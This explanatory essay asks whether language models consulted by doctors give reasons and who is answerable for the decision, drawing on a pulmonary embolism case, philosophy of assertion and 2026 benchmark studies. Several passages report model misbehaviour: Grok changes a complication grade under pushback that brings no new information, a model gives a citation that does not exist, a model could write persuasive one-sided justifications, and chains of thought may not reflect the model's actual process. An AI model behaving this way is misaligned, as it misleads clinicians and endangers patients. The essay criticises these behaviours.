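# Generative AI as a co-reasoner in medicine: whether language models give reasons, and who answers for the decision

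## Clinical reasoning, language models and kinds of responsibility

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write their answers piece by piece. Many doctors now consult them about patients. A doctor can type in symptoms, test results and a medical history, and the model returns a diagnosis or a treatment plan with an argument for it. If the argument looks weak, the doctor can object and get another reply. Ethicists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the model takes part in clinical reasoning, somewhat as a colleague would, or whether it only produces text and the people who read it do all the reasoning. The dispute matters in practice because a doctor has to be able to justify a treatment to the patient and, if things go badly, perhaps to a court.

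### How doctors reason about a patient

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old who comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The case, drafted with the help of clinical experts, shows the ordinary steps of clinical reasoning well.

The doctor starts by gathering information from the patient, the physical examination and the medical record. The record shows chronic kidney disease and past bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Neither explains the breathlessness, but both will matter later.

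The doctor then lists possible diagnoses, known as a differential diagnosis. For this patient it might include a heart attack, pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung). Even an unlikely illness that kills quickly stays on the list until the doctor has good grounds to rule it out.

The doctor then revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. The rule for doing this correctly is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

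odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of people with the disease who get this test result, divided by the share of people without the disease who get it. Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor puts the chance of a clot at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The test is positive in 90 percent of people with a clot and 10 percent of people without one, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. It raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 percent. A negative result would lower the probability to just under 3 percent. Few doctors do this sum at the bedside, but good judgment roughly agrees with it, and the starting probability matters as much as the test. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) points out that in general practice, serious disease is rare at a first visit,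 symptoms are often vague and few tests are at hand. The same chest pain therefore has a lower starting probability of serious disease there than in an emergency department.

Choosing a test is itself a decision. A test is worth doing if some possible result would change what the doctor does next and the information justifies the cost and risk. The usual scan for a lung clot needs an injected dye, which is a concern for someone with damaged kidneys. In this case the doctors do the scan and find a small clot in a minor branch of the lung arteries (a "subsegmental" embolism).

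That settles the diagnosis but not the treatment. The standard treatment is anticoagulation with drugs such as heparin, which keep the clot from growing and new ones from forming but raise the risk of bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues cite a death rate as high as 30 percent for untreated acute pulmonary embolism in general. They also cite work suggesting that small clots in small arteries may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily. They describe the evidence as mixed and say the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

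So the doctor has to compare two quantities. One is the reduction in the chance of a dangerous clot, multiplied by how bad such a clot would be for this patient. The other is the added chance of a serious bleed, multiplied by how bad the bleed would be. Clinical studies can in principle supply the probabilities, but not how bad each outcome would be for the patient, which depends on what the patient cares about and fears. If the drug lowered the risk of a clot by three percentage points and raised the risk of a bleed by three, the decision would depend on which harm the patient considered worse. This patient is stable, has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and worries about bleeding.

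### From a score to an argument

Software has contributed to such decisions since the 1980s. A decision support system is any program that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) bring the idea of "co-reasoning" between doctors and patients into the debate on medical AI. They also relay a classification of decision support systems by how much the software does. Conventional systems take in patient data and give the doctor a "statement for consideration". Integrative systems also collect the data themselves and write to the patient's record. Fully automated systems take over part of the decision.

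A conventional system typically produces a score or a label, such as a 12 percent risk of a clot or the word "malignant" beside an image. A doctor can ask how often such scores have been right in the past, but a bare score gives the doctor no premise to dispute. If it looks wrong, the doctor can discard it, trust it anyway, or investigate by other means.

Pozzi and colleagues built their case around a system close to this type. They know of no existing AI system for choosing a treatment once doctors have diagnosed a lung clot, so they imagined one, called PE-TER. It recommends for or against drugs, adjusts its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding, and chooses among full-dose anticoagulants, a short course of them, and clot-dissolving drugs. They assume that it performs about as well as human clinicians and that the hospital has used it routinely for more than five years. PE-TER recommends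 full-dose anticoagulation for the 75-year-old, but Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

In the version of the case used here, the adviser is a language model that states its reasons. It makes the same recommendation, with text roughly like this: the scan confirms a clot; untreated clots in the lung can kill; stable patients with similar records have done best on the full dose; the past bleeding and kidney disease require careful follow-up but do not outweigh the danger of the clot. Dr. Parker can dispute any of these points. If Parker types that the clot is very small, or that the patient dreads another bleed, the model will produce new text that addresses the point and may change the recommendation.

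A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns them into numbers. A mathematical function with billions of adjustable values then computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "the patient should receive", the token that begins "anticoagulation" might get a high probability and "close", as in "close monitoring", a lower one. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. A page of clinical argument takes many hundreds of these rounds.

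Developers set the adjustable values by training the model. They first run it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the values so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further rounds of training favor answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. To predict medical text well, a model has to learn a lot about medicine, including how doctors argue. But the same procedure produces both sound and unsound arguments, and it can produce a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Because of the randomness, the model can also give different answers to the same question.

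Many medical products search a chosen database for relevant passages, which the model uses along with its training to compose an answer. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, by Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, explains this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenEvidence, a platform for medical professionals in the United States, works this way, using sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its owners can keep the answers current by adding to the database, without retraining the model.

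A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or along with its answer. It can improve the answer because each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written. A model that first writes that the patient's kidneys clear drugs slowly is more likely to go on to a suitable dose than one that names a dose straight away. Developers now train models to produce long chains of thought by rewarding the ones that end in correct answers. Because this training rewards the final answer, it doesn't by itself ensure that the written steps accurately record how the model got there. Users often see only a summary of these steps.

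### How many doctors use language models, and for what

The largest count comes from a study by Anupam Jena of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. It covers about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, the platform's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Physicians made up 556,200 of the people in the study, according to *When the answer will be there* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's essay on the findings. The average user went from asking 18 questions a month to 39.5 (Yesil, 2026, *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*). Together, these figures imply about 28 million questions a month by the end of the period, which is consistent with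 the statement in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) that physicians put millions of clinical questions to AI tools each week.

Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9 percent of the questions. Treatment and management made up 33.1 percent of all questions and diagnosis 13.9 percent, so Dr. Parker's question about how to manage a clot already found on a scan is of the more common kind. Doctors also often asked about matters outside their own specialty. The share of such questions ranged from 35 percent among oncologists to 88 percent among emergency physicians. The emergency figure is probably high in part because emergency patients have conditions from every specialty. Physicians within ten years of graduation accounted for a share of the platform's use that was 2.54 times their share of the workforce. Radiologists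 and orthopedic surgeons hardly used it.

These figures come from one company's platform, and three of the researchers work for that company. Jena and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions by topic. They counted questions but did not measure whether the answers were right or patients did better.

Surveys cover more tools but measure use less precisely. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 percent of responding US physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81 percent also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Both figures cover AI of every kind, including software that translates or drafts visit notes. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, reported by 39 percent, up from 13 percent in 2024.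 Seventeen percent reported using AI to help with diagnosis.

In a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, 92 percent used generative AI in clinical practice, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*. That is much higher than the American Medical Association's 72 percent, which is odd because the American figure covers a broader category of software. Differences in country, sampling and wording may explain the gap, and the 72 percent is the safer figure for the United States.

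Smaller studies show in more detail what doctors do with the answers. Bagla and colleagues surveyed hospital-based clinicians at one large US hospital in August and September 2025, when the hospital endorsed no such tool. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in their clinical work. Of those 36, 31 used it to generate possible diagnoses and 31 used it to decide on management. These findings are compatible with the low share of diagnostic questions on OpenEvidence, because nearly every user can ask about diagnosis occasionally while most questions are about something else. Most of these clinicians used AI in under a quarter of cases for any given task.

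Dreher and colleagues interviewed 17 trainees in German general practice between March and June 2026. The trainees' most frequent use of language models was to look for possible diagnoses in unclear cases, followed by asking questions about drugs. Nine used a model to check a judgment they had already formed, sometimes because there was no senior doctor to ask. Some also questioned the model about its replies. One of them described the aim this way: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Three admitted that a model's output had swayed them strongly.

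### Answerability, accountability and liability

Fourteen of the 17 trainees said the decision remains the doctor's. Suppose Dr. Parker defers to the model and prescribes the full dose, and the patient has a serious bleed. Calling Parker responsible could mean several things.

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability. As Levy summarizes the distinction in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to people when it expresses who they are and what they value, and they are accountable for it when others can fairly sanction them for it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes this as the contrast between being responsible and holding someone responsible. If Parker chose the drug out of a settled conviction that preventing clots matters more than a patient's fear of bleeding, the choice is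 attributable to Parker, whether or not anyone may fairly penalize Parker for it.

Philosophers after Watson introduced answerability, which is not one of his two faces of responsibility. They disagree about whether it is a separate kind of responsibility or the single idea underlying the others. People are answerable for a decision when others can properly ask them to justify it. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that starts from Watson's notion of accountability, distinguishes answerability from liability and identifies two requirements for answerability. The person must have the relevant capacities both when acting and when questioned, and whoever asks must be ready to listen to the reply. In medicine, patients are usually the first people entitled to ask. Pozzi and colleagues describe answerability to patients as the ability to reconstruct the reasons behind a treatment,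 and they treat it as a condition underlying accountability.

A clinician can owe an explanation without being accountable, in the sense of being open to blame or sanction. If Parker had chosen monitoring and the clot had grown, Parker would still owe the patient an explanation, and that explanation might be adequate. Accountability applies when the decision falls short of what others could reasonably expect.

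Liability is a matter of law. In disputes over medical harm, it usually means a duty to compensate the injured person, though the chapter on criminal responsibility deals with conviction and punishment. The duty to compensate can fall on someone whom nobody blames, as when a hospital has to pay for an employee's mistake. Physicians care where it falls. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear rules on liability came first.

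Blame is harder to place, because most philosophers hold that it requires both control and knowledge. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused some acts done under compulsion or in ignorance. Control means, roughly, that the person could have acted otherwise or at least steered what happened. For a long time philosophers studied it mainly through the problem of free will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Knowledge means that the person understood, or should have understood, what they were doing and what could come of it. So a doctor who prescribes a drug without looking at the patient's kidney tests can't plead ignorance of the kidney disease.

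Control and knowledge both come in degrees, and when a doctor uses a language model, they are divided among several people. Parker has control because he or she signs the prescription, but has less of it if the hospital penalizes doctors who depart from the model's advice. Parker has met the patient but cannot inspect the computation behind the recommendation. The company that built the model knows far more about how it tends to fail, but knows nothing about this patient. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm where nobody involved had enough knowledge or control to meet the usual conditions for responsibility.

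## Deciding whether a model gives reasons or only outputs

Dr. Parker owes the patient a justification for the treatment, and the language model seems to supply one ready-made. Whether the model's output is a justification depends on what counts as giving a reason. Medical ethicists first asked this about conversations between doctors and patients, where nobody doubts that both sides can reason, and their answers provide a standard for judging a language model.

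### Doctors and patients as "fellow workers"

Laws and guidelines on medical AI often demand a "human in the loop", meaning a person who controls the important decisions. Salloch and Eriksen complain in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* that this person's role remains unclear. Their answer draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Immanuel Kant, whose conception of reason she calls "political". On her reading, people disagree, nothing guarantees that their views will eventually fit together, and nobody has the authority to dictate what the rest must think. They reason together by offering claims that others can follow and dispute, and by accepting others' claims when those are sound. Someone who backs a claim only with force isn't reasoning with anyone. O'Neill borrows Kant's phrase "fellow workers" for people who reason together in this way.

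Salloch and Eriksen want doctors to treat patients as partners in interpreting a decision support system's output. This goes further than the usual ideal of shared decision-making, in which the patient mainly contributes preferences. The 75-year-old's dread of another bleed is a preference, but the patient also reports that anticoagulants have gone badly before, a factual claim that bears on how likely another bleed is. A doctor who discounts such claims because they conflict with the software's output can harm the patient. In one of their examples, a high score from software that predicts opioid misuse can lead a doctor to disbelieve a patient's account and withhold a painkiller that would have helped.

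Patients can play this part by asking questions, which doesn't take much medical knowledge. If the patient asks why such a small clot needs the full dose, Parker can't reasonably answer that the model recommended it. Parker has to look for a reason, and may find that there isn't a good one. Salloch and Eriksen think this pressure could counter automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when one's own judgment is better. They cite research on accountability in which people reasoned in a more balanced way when they knew they would have to give reasons but didn't know what kind.

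There is little evidence for this remedy. Salloch and Eriksen report that making users more accountable, or telling doctors about automation bias, has done little to reduce that bias. Letting clinicians experience a system's failures helps somewhat, but mostly with the kind of advice that failed. Salloch and Eriksen expect a patient's questions to work better because conversation exerts more dynamic pressure, and they would add screens that show the relevant data beside the recommendation. Their proposal is plausible, but they cite no trial of this combination.

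Salloch and Eriksen anticipate the complaint that co-reasoning demands too much of doctors and of patients, some of whom are too ill to take part. They reply that parts of medicine already work this way, and that doctors should combine co-reasoning with other principles, such as efficiency and accuracy. They say they left the idea vague on purpose, because screening, surgery and the care of children need different arrangements, perhaps a checklist in one clinic and a redesigned interface in another. These replies make the proposal easier to accept, but make it hard for a hospital to tell whether it is complying. They answer more firmly a third worry, that patients would share the blame. A patient who joins in the reasoning becomes answerable, because others may ask what supports a claim, but does not become accountable for the result.

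In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, Holm and Ploug (2024) compare the doctor to a car mechanic. Danish mechanics train for four and a half years, and it is no injustice to give a customer a simplified account of why the car won't go into reverse. A mechanic would be wrong to refuse an explanation when asked, or to brush off a polite objection. But customers may also drop off the car and collect it later without asking anything. Holm and Ploug conclude that patients should have the option of an explanation, but that doctors have no duty to explain what nobody has asked about and patients have no duty to join in the reasoning.

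They also argue that the case for co-reasoning does not depend on AI. If a patient's questions improve a doctor's thinking, they should do so whether the doctor relied on software, a textbook or habit. That seems right, but it does little to weaken Salloch and Eriksen's argument, because a remedy for automation bias is just as useful if it also helps with other faults.

Holm and Ploug's objection about trust is more serious. Salloch and Eriksen write that a rudimentary explanation may be enough for a patient because it can establish trust, which they call "the success condition of explanations in this context". Holm and Ploug imagine a doctor who knows which facts about a system reassure patients and which alarm them. If trust were the measure of success, the doctor should mention the reassuring facts and suppress the others, which would be deceptive. So a good explanation must meet some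 standard besides its effect on the listener. This matters even more for language models, because developers train them partly on which answers human raters prefer.

### From patients to language models

Holm and Ploug add that the doctor is often the one who needs the explanation, as when a scan report arrives and its author is hard to reach. Parker is in a similar position with the model, except that Parker can question it at any hour. A 2026 commentary, *How generative AI reconfigure clinician–AI and clinician–patient relationships*, treats this as a fundamental change. Clinicians deliberate in language, which older software handled poorly, so its results served as evidence or signals and it never became one of the "speakers". Language models have largely removed that obstacle.

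*The American Journal of Bioethics* published more than a dozen commentaries on Salloch and Eriksen's article, and at least two were about machines. *Reasons in the Loop* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2024) discusses the role of language models in medical co-reasoning, and *A Knower Without a Voice* (Gilmore-Szott and Dougherty) discusses co-reasoning with machine learning.

People who disagree about whether a model gives reasons often have different standards in mind. Three are worth separating, each harder to meet than the one before:

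- **Content:** does the text contain a consideration that bears on the case and that a reader can check?
- **Revision:** does the source change its conclusion when someone defeats that consideration?
- **Commitment:** can others hold the source to what it asserts?

A printed textbook can pass the content test but not the revision test. A specialist down the corridor normally passes all three.

### Considerations that a doctor can check

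PE-TER, the imagined system that only recommends a treatment, immediately fails the content test. The language model's argument for the full dose needs to be examined more closely because its sentences differ considerably.

Parker can confirm that there is a clot by opening the scan. Untreated clots can kill, which is relevant, but the high death rate is for lung clots in general, and this one is small. Parker can check the claim and find that it supports the drug less strongly than it first seemed to.

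The statement that stable patients with similar records have done best on the full dose would be the strongest point if Parker could check it, but the model has named no study. If it did name one, Parker would still need to look it up before relying on it. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, asked three models, all since superseded, for the key trials of a class of heart failure drugs. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, gave a reference that Qi and Pan could not find in the scientific literature.

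The model's last point is that the past bleeding and the kidney disease do not outweigh the danger of the clot. Parker can't look that up, because it is a verdict. Salloch and Eriksen object that words like "weigh" and "balance" in ethical guidelines are metaphors that don't specify the reasoning required. The same objection applies to the model's claim, which gives the result of a comparison but leaves out how bad a bleed would be for this patient. O'Neill denies that there is any metric for trading off different kinds of norms, and compares judgment to solving equations, where several constraints together narrow down the answer. Parker might treat the danger of the clot, the history of bleeding and the patient's fear as constraints and look for a plan that respects all three, perhaps close monitoring with the drug held in reserve.

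Parts of the text pass, and there is a simple argument that this is enough to say the model has given Parker a reason. Whether this patient needs the drug depends on facts about the clot, the patient and the drug, and on what the patient cares about, no matter who brings those facts up. A good reason is therefore just as good if it comes from a student, an anonymous note or a machine.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, come close to this view. They want doctors to assess a system's reasons much as they would a colleague's, and to keep or change their own judgment accordingly. In one of their examples, a doctor prefers one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a certain disease, and changes the plan. In another, a nurse suspects cardiac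 arrest but can't say why, and the system's explanation cites the patient's breathing pattern. Neither case needs a conversation, and Lim and colleagues point out that a friend can help with a decision by sending a single letter. The German trainee interviewed by Dreher and colleagues, who wanted models to inspire but not persuade, was applying roughly the same standard.

But Lim and colleagues think an argument must be more than plausible. They use a distinction from the bioethicist Muralidharan and colleagues between explaining a decision, which means showing how someone reached it, and justifying it, which means showing why it is right. If someone reports a colleague for stealing office supplies, but does so purely out of dislike, the dislike explains the report and the theft justifies it. A machine's explanation can also fail to justify its decision. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine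 a system that recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a patient named Hal, largely because Hal likes badminton. That explanation could be accurate and still give Hal no reason to refuse chemotherapy. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton might stand in for an active life, which would be worth discussing with Hal. If so, the doctor has to supply the reason, using the explanation as a clue.

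Lim and colleagues worry more about the opposite case, in which a language model could produce a fine justification for any recommendation, whatever had led to it. They compare such a model to a gifted rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend every decision, good or bad, and whose speeches patients would be wise to ignore. In Bayesian terms, a convincing argument from the rhetorician has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is just as likely when the decision is wrong. Lim and colleagues accept that such justifications could help in principle, but they prefer systems whose workings doctors can understand. If such a system has a record of accuracy, the doctor at least knows that its way of reaching conclusions tends to work.

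A chain of thought may not meet this demand. Wang, Xiong and colleagues write in *Reasoning-driven large language models in medicine* that models that reveal their intermediate steps offer "transparency and traceability". Lim and colleagues would count the steps as transparent only if they closely matched the process that produced the answer, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

The rhetorician threatens the simple argument less than it first appears when Parker can check the facts. If a rhetorician says that the patient's kidneys are failing, Parker can check the laboratory results. But an advocate can also mislead with true statements by choosing them all from one side. The model's argument for the full dose never mentions how small the clot is, and Parker could verify every sentence in it without noticing the omission. The content test checks one consideration at a time,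 so it can miss that a set of sound considerations makes a bad case. Parker also needs to find out what happens when someone brings up the other side.

### Changing the conclusion when a reason fails

Parker can attack the model's argument in two ways. One is to add a fact that counts directly against the drug, for instance that the patient had another bleed last week. The other is to show that a premise doesn't support the conclusion, by pointing out that the high death rate covers clots of every size. Either way, a source that was really reasoning should weaken its recommendation or find other support for it. This is close to what Salloch and Eriksen take from O'Neill, who holds that reasoning requires being open to challenge and accepting valid claims.

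A source that gives way to every objection also fails the test. In a 2026 urology study, *Automating Clavien–Dindo classification with large language models in percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, the chatbot Grok graded a bladder catheterization IIIa on a scale of surgical complications. When the researchers asked whether it could be grade I, Grok switched to that grade and offered a reason for it, though they had given it no new information.

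Suppose a model drops its recommendation after 90 percent of sound objections and 80 percent of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1. If Parker thought beforehand that an objection had an even chance of being sound, seeing the model drop its recommendation should raise that chance only to 53 percent. If the model did so after just 10 percent of unsound objections, the same response would raise it to 90 percent. Parker can therefore conclude very little from a single dropped recommendation without some idea of how easily the model drops its recommendations in general.

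Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think that doing well on this measure is at least a strong point in a model's favor. People who make a claim normally have to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their grounds, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it if it turns out to lack support. In their view, advanced chatbots do all this "to an impressive degree", while clocks and recorded messages do none of it. But Williams and Bayne don't infer from this behavior alone that chatbots make claims in the full sense.

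O'Neill's standard also requires more than good behavior. Fellow workers try to think from other people's standpoints and strive to see the point of what they say, and a transcript can't prove that anyone is striving. Doctors also judge their colleagues partly by behavior, since they can't see into a colleague's mind, but Parker knows too that a colleague went through similar training, cares about patients and will be back at work tomorrow. Parker has less evidence about the model. This matters a good deal when Parker has to accept a claim from the model without checking it, but hardly matters when Parker only wants help finding the weak points of an argument.

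### Taking a model's word

Doctors often take other people's word. If a hematologist tells Parker that patients like this one have done well on the full dose, Parker may act on it without asking to see the data, because the hematologist has vouched for the claim. If it proves false, Parker can demand an explanation, and the hematologist's reputation will suffer. Philosophers call the hematologist's act assertion, and accepting a claim on this basis is relying on testimony. The model's sentence about similar patients also looks like testimony, but whether it is depends partly on whether a language model can assert anything.

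Besides chatbots' behavior, Williams and Bayne offer two reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function, because developers adjust models after their initial training to make the answers more accurate, and people keep using them because the answers are often right. Second, people already treat only some of a chatbot's sentences as assertions. They call a false sentence a "hallucination" when it answers a medical question, but not when it appears in a short story. That complaint makes sense only if the chatbot was presenting the sentence as fact.

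They then set out four objections. The first is that a speaker has to understand what it asserts, and a system trained only on text may not grasp what words like "sad" or "red" refer to. Many current models also process images and sound, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because no model has felt a symptom such as breathlessness. The second is that assertion requires beliefs and intentions. Ants that happened to trace a true sentence in the sand would not have asserted it. The third, based on some influential theories, is that a speaker must also intend the listener to recognize what the speaker is trying to do, which requires some grasp of other minds. The fourth is that assertion has rules that apply only to speakers who stand in the right relation to them.

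As Williams and Bayne report, the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn develop this last objection. They hold that a speaker can make assertions only if listeners can sanction it for breaking the rules. This requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition, and some may meet the second, because developers use human ratings to adjust them. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say that the criticism punishes it.

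Almotahari (2025) uses an ethical argument to reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. On this account, cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for their listeners, meaning they are disposed to take proper account of what the listener is trying to find out when they speak. Anyone who benefits from such respect in a joint activity without returning it is freeloading, so if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect. Almotahari holds that users owe chatbots no respect, and infers that chatbots have no discursive respect for them. Because people normally pass on knowledge by assertion through this kind of cooperation, Almotahari concludes that current models cannot assert.

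An obvious objection is that whether a model asserts anything is only a matter of words. Almotahari quotes an example from Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Travelers learn the gate number either way, so nothing seems to be missing if we call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion". Almotahari replies that either quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, in which case models can't do it, or it is a different way of passing on knowledge, perhaps more like that of a reliable clock. The epistemologist Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from indicators, from which people can learn things.

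Almotahari's argument depends heavily on the premise that anything with discursive respect would have a moral claim on its listeners. A skeptic could say that a model might be reliably disposed to fit its answers to what users need to know without having any moral claim on them, and that only this disposition matters to a user who wants the truth. Almotahari also concedes that using "assertion" in this narrow sense is partly a choice of terminology. Still, the distinction between informants and indicators is useful to Parker whatever one thinks of the ethics. If the model is an indicator, its sentence about similar patients deserves only as much belief as its record on such sentences supports, and its confident tone is no further reason to believe it.

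Others try to find a middle position. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, lists rules that might govern assertion, such as asserting only what is true, only what one has warrant for, or only what one knows. The book proposes asking whether a machine could follow each rule, and then adjusting theories of assertion that fit only humans. Williams and Bayne doubt that this will work, because Cappelen and Dever have neither worked out the revised theory nor shown that it improves on existing ones.

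Another middle position is that chatbots speak on someone else's behalf. The philosopher Philip Nickel, whose view Williams and Bayne also describe, compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but her father is making the request. In Parker's case, the company behind the model would be making the claim about similar patients. But speech on someone's behalf normally has a clear person behind it. The father knows what he sent his daughter to ask for, whereas nobody at the company has heard of this patient. Nickel allows that responsibility may lie with nobody. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", borderline cases of a capacity to assert that develops in stages.

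Qi and Pan bring this dispute into medicine. They describe clinical judgment as a "normative act" whose legitimacy depends on who makes the judgment, by what standards of evidence, and with what commitment to taking responsibility for the outcome. On this view, the same recommendation with the same argument can be a proper judgment when Parker makes it and something less when a model generates it. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who makes a claim commits to accepting what follows from it and to defending or withdrawing it if challenged. Brandom calls the practice of making and defending claims the "space of reasons," a phrase he took from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Qi and Pan conclude that models produce well-formed sentences but hold no position in this space. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies Brandom's standard to one of Claude's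 answers. "Reason-shaped prose" is what the answer would be if the model took on none of the commitments Brandom describes.

Their experiment supports this less than they suggest. They asked the three models to recommend treatments for two imaginary patients, one with heart failure and one with lung cancer, and complain that the answers often used passive and vague wording that hid who was judging. Gemini's answer read more like one person advising another, but they call that only a simulation of responsibility. This is consistent, because their standard concerns the speaker's standing and no wording could have met it, but it means that their conclusion depends mostly on the philosophical argument and gets little support from the data.

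Some publishers already use a standard of this kind. Earp (2025), in *Doing ethics with AI*, notes that most major medical and bioethics publishers refuse to list language models as authors, on the ground that the models lack moral agency and can't take responsibility for what they produce. Many of these publishers let human authors use a model to edit or clarify their text if they disclose it. They therefore distinguish contributing to a text from taking responsibility for it. Earp also explores whether a model could act as something like a "junior author", which suggests that this distinction is harder to make when the model does more than edit.

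A model that passes the revision test but fails the commitment test is unfamiliar. The online essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that until recently, people could safely infer that anything able to reason could also bear responsibility, because only people could reason. According to the essay, language models can reason, but they can't make amends or be penalized, and they don't continue to exist as a single thing. If Parker returns the next day to complain about the model's advice, a new conversation may begin with no record of that advice, and the model may recommend monitoring.

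The commitment therefore has to come from outside the model. Qi and Pan would use models as components in a process where named people approve, explain and correct the result. Salloch and Eriksen observe that clinicians vouch, openly or not, for the tools they use. Suppose Parker checks the model's warning about untreated clots, decides that it still applies to a clot this small, and repeats it to the patient. Parker has now given the patient a reason and can defend it at the next visit, whether or not the model gave one. If Parker instead repeats the line about similar patients without checking it, the patient will take it as a doctor's word, but Parker can support it only with the model's record of being right.

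## Testing how well models reason about patients

When Dr. Parker can't check one of the model's claims, the best evidence for it is how often the model has been right about similar patients. Researchers estimate this by testing models on cases with known answers, often comparing their scores with those of doctors on the same cases. In the most prominent tests of 2026, models working alone beat doctors, sometimes by a wide margin. Other researchers found that models stopped gathering information too early and did much worse when evidence was limited. These findings are compatible because the tests required models to do different things.

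### An OpenAI model against physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments that compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians. OpenAI trained these models to write a long chain of thought before answering. Most experiments used o1-preview, released in September 2024, and newer models had overtaken it well before *Science* published the results in April 2026.

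One experiment used 143 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series of diagnostic puzzles, which developers have used as a benchmark for diagnostic software since the 1950s. The model o1-preview read each case and listed possible diagnoses. Two physicians scored the lists from 0, for a list with nothing close to the right diagnosis, to 5, for a list that included it. The model included the right diagnosis in 78 percent of cases and listed it first in 52 percent. On 70 of the cases, it listed the right diagnosis or a very close one 89 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the older GPT-4.

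Because the journal had published these cases, the model might have seen some of the answers in training. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared cases from before and after o1-preview's training cutoff. The model included the right diagnosis in 80 percent of the earlier cases and 74 percent of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, considers memorization unlikely but thinks only a study of future patients could rule it out.

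Another experiment was closer to Dr. Parker's problem because it tested decisions about what to do next for a patient. It used five written cases and a scoring guide that 25 experts had helped develop. The median score was 89 percent for o1-preview and 42 percent for GPT-4. In an earlier study of the same cases, physicians scored 34 percent with ordinary references and 41 percent with access to GPT-4.

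The lead of o1-preview was less certain on other tests. On six diagnostic cases that had never been made public, it scored 97 percent, while physicians using ordinary references scored 74 percent. With so few cases, the difference was not statistically significant. Five other cases tested estimates of how likely a diagnosis was before and after a test result. On these, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and the estimates of 553 clinicians varied much more widely.

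The best of the six experiments used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur and colleagues took each record as it stood at three points: triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is; after a doctor's first evaluation; and admission to a ward or intensive care. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the text alone. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told which came from the model, and they could seldom guess. The table shows the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

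| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First evaluation by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the real cases, in which the model correctly connected a patient's illness with a history of lupus in the records. Lupus is an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

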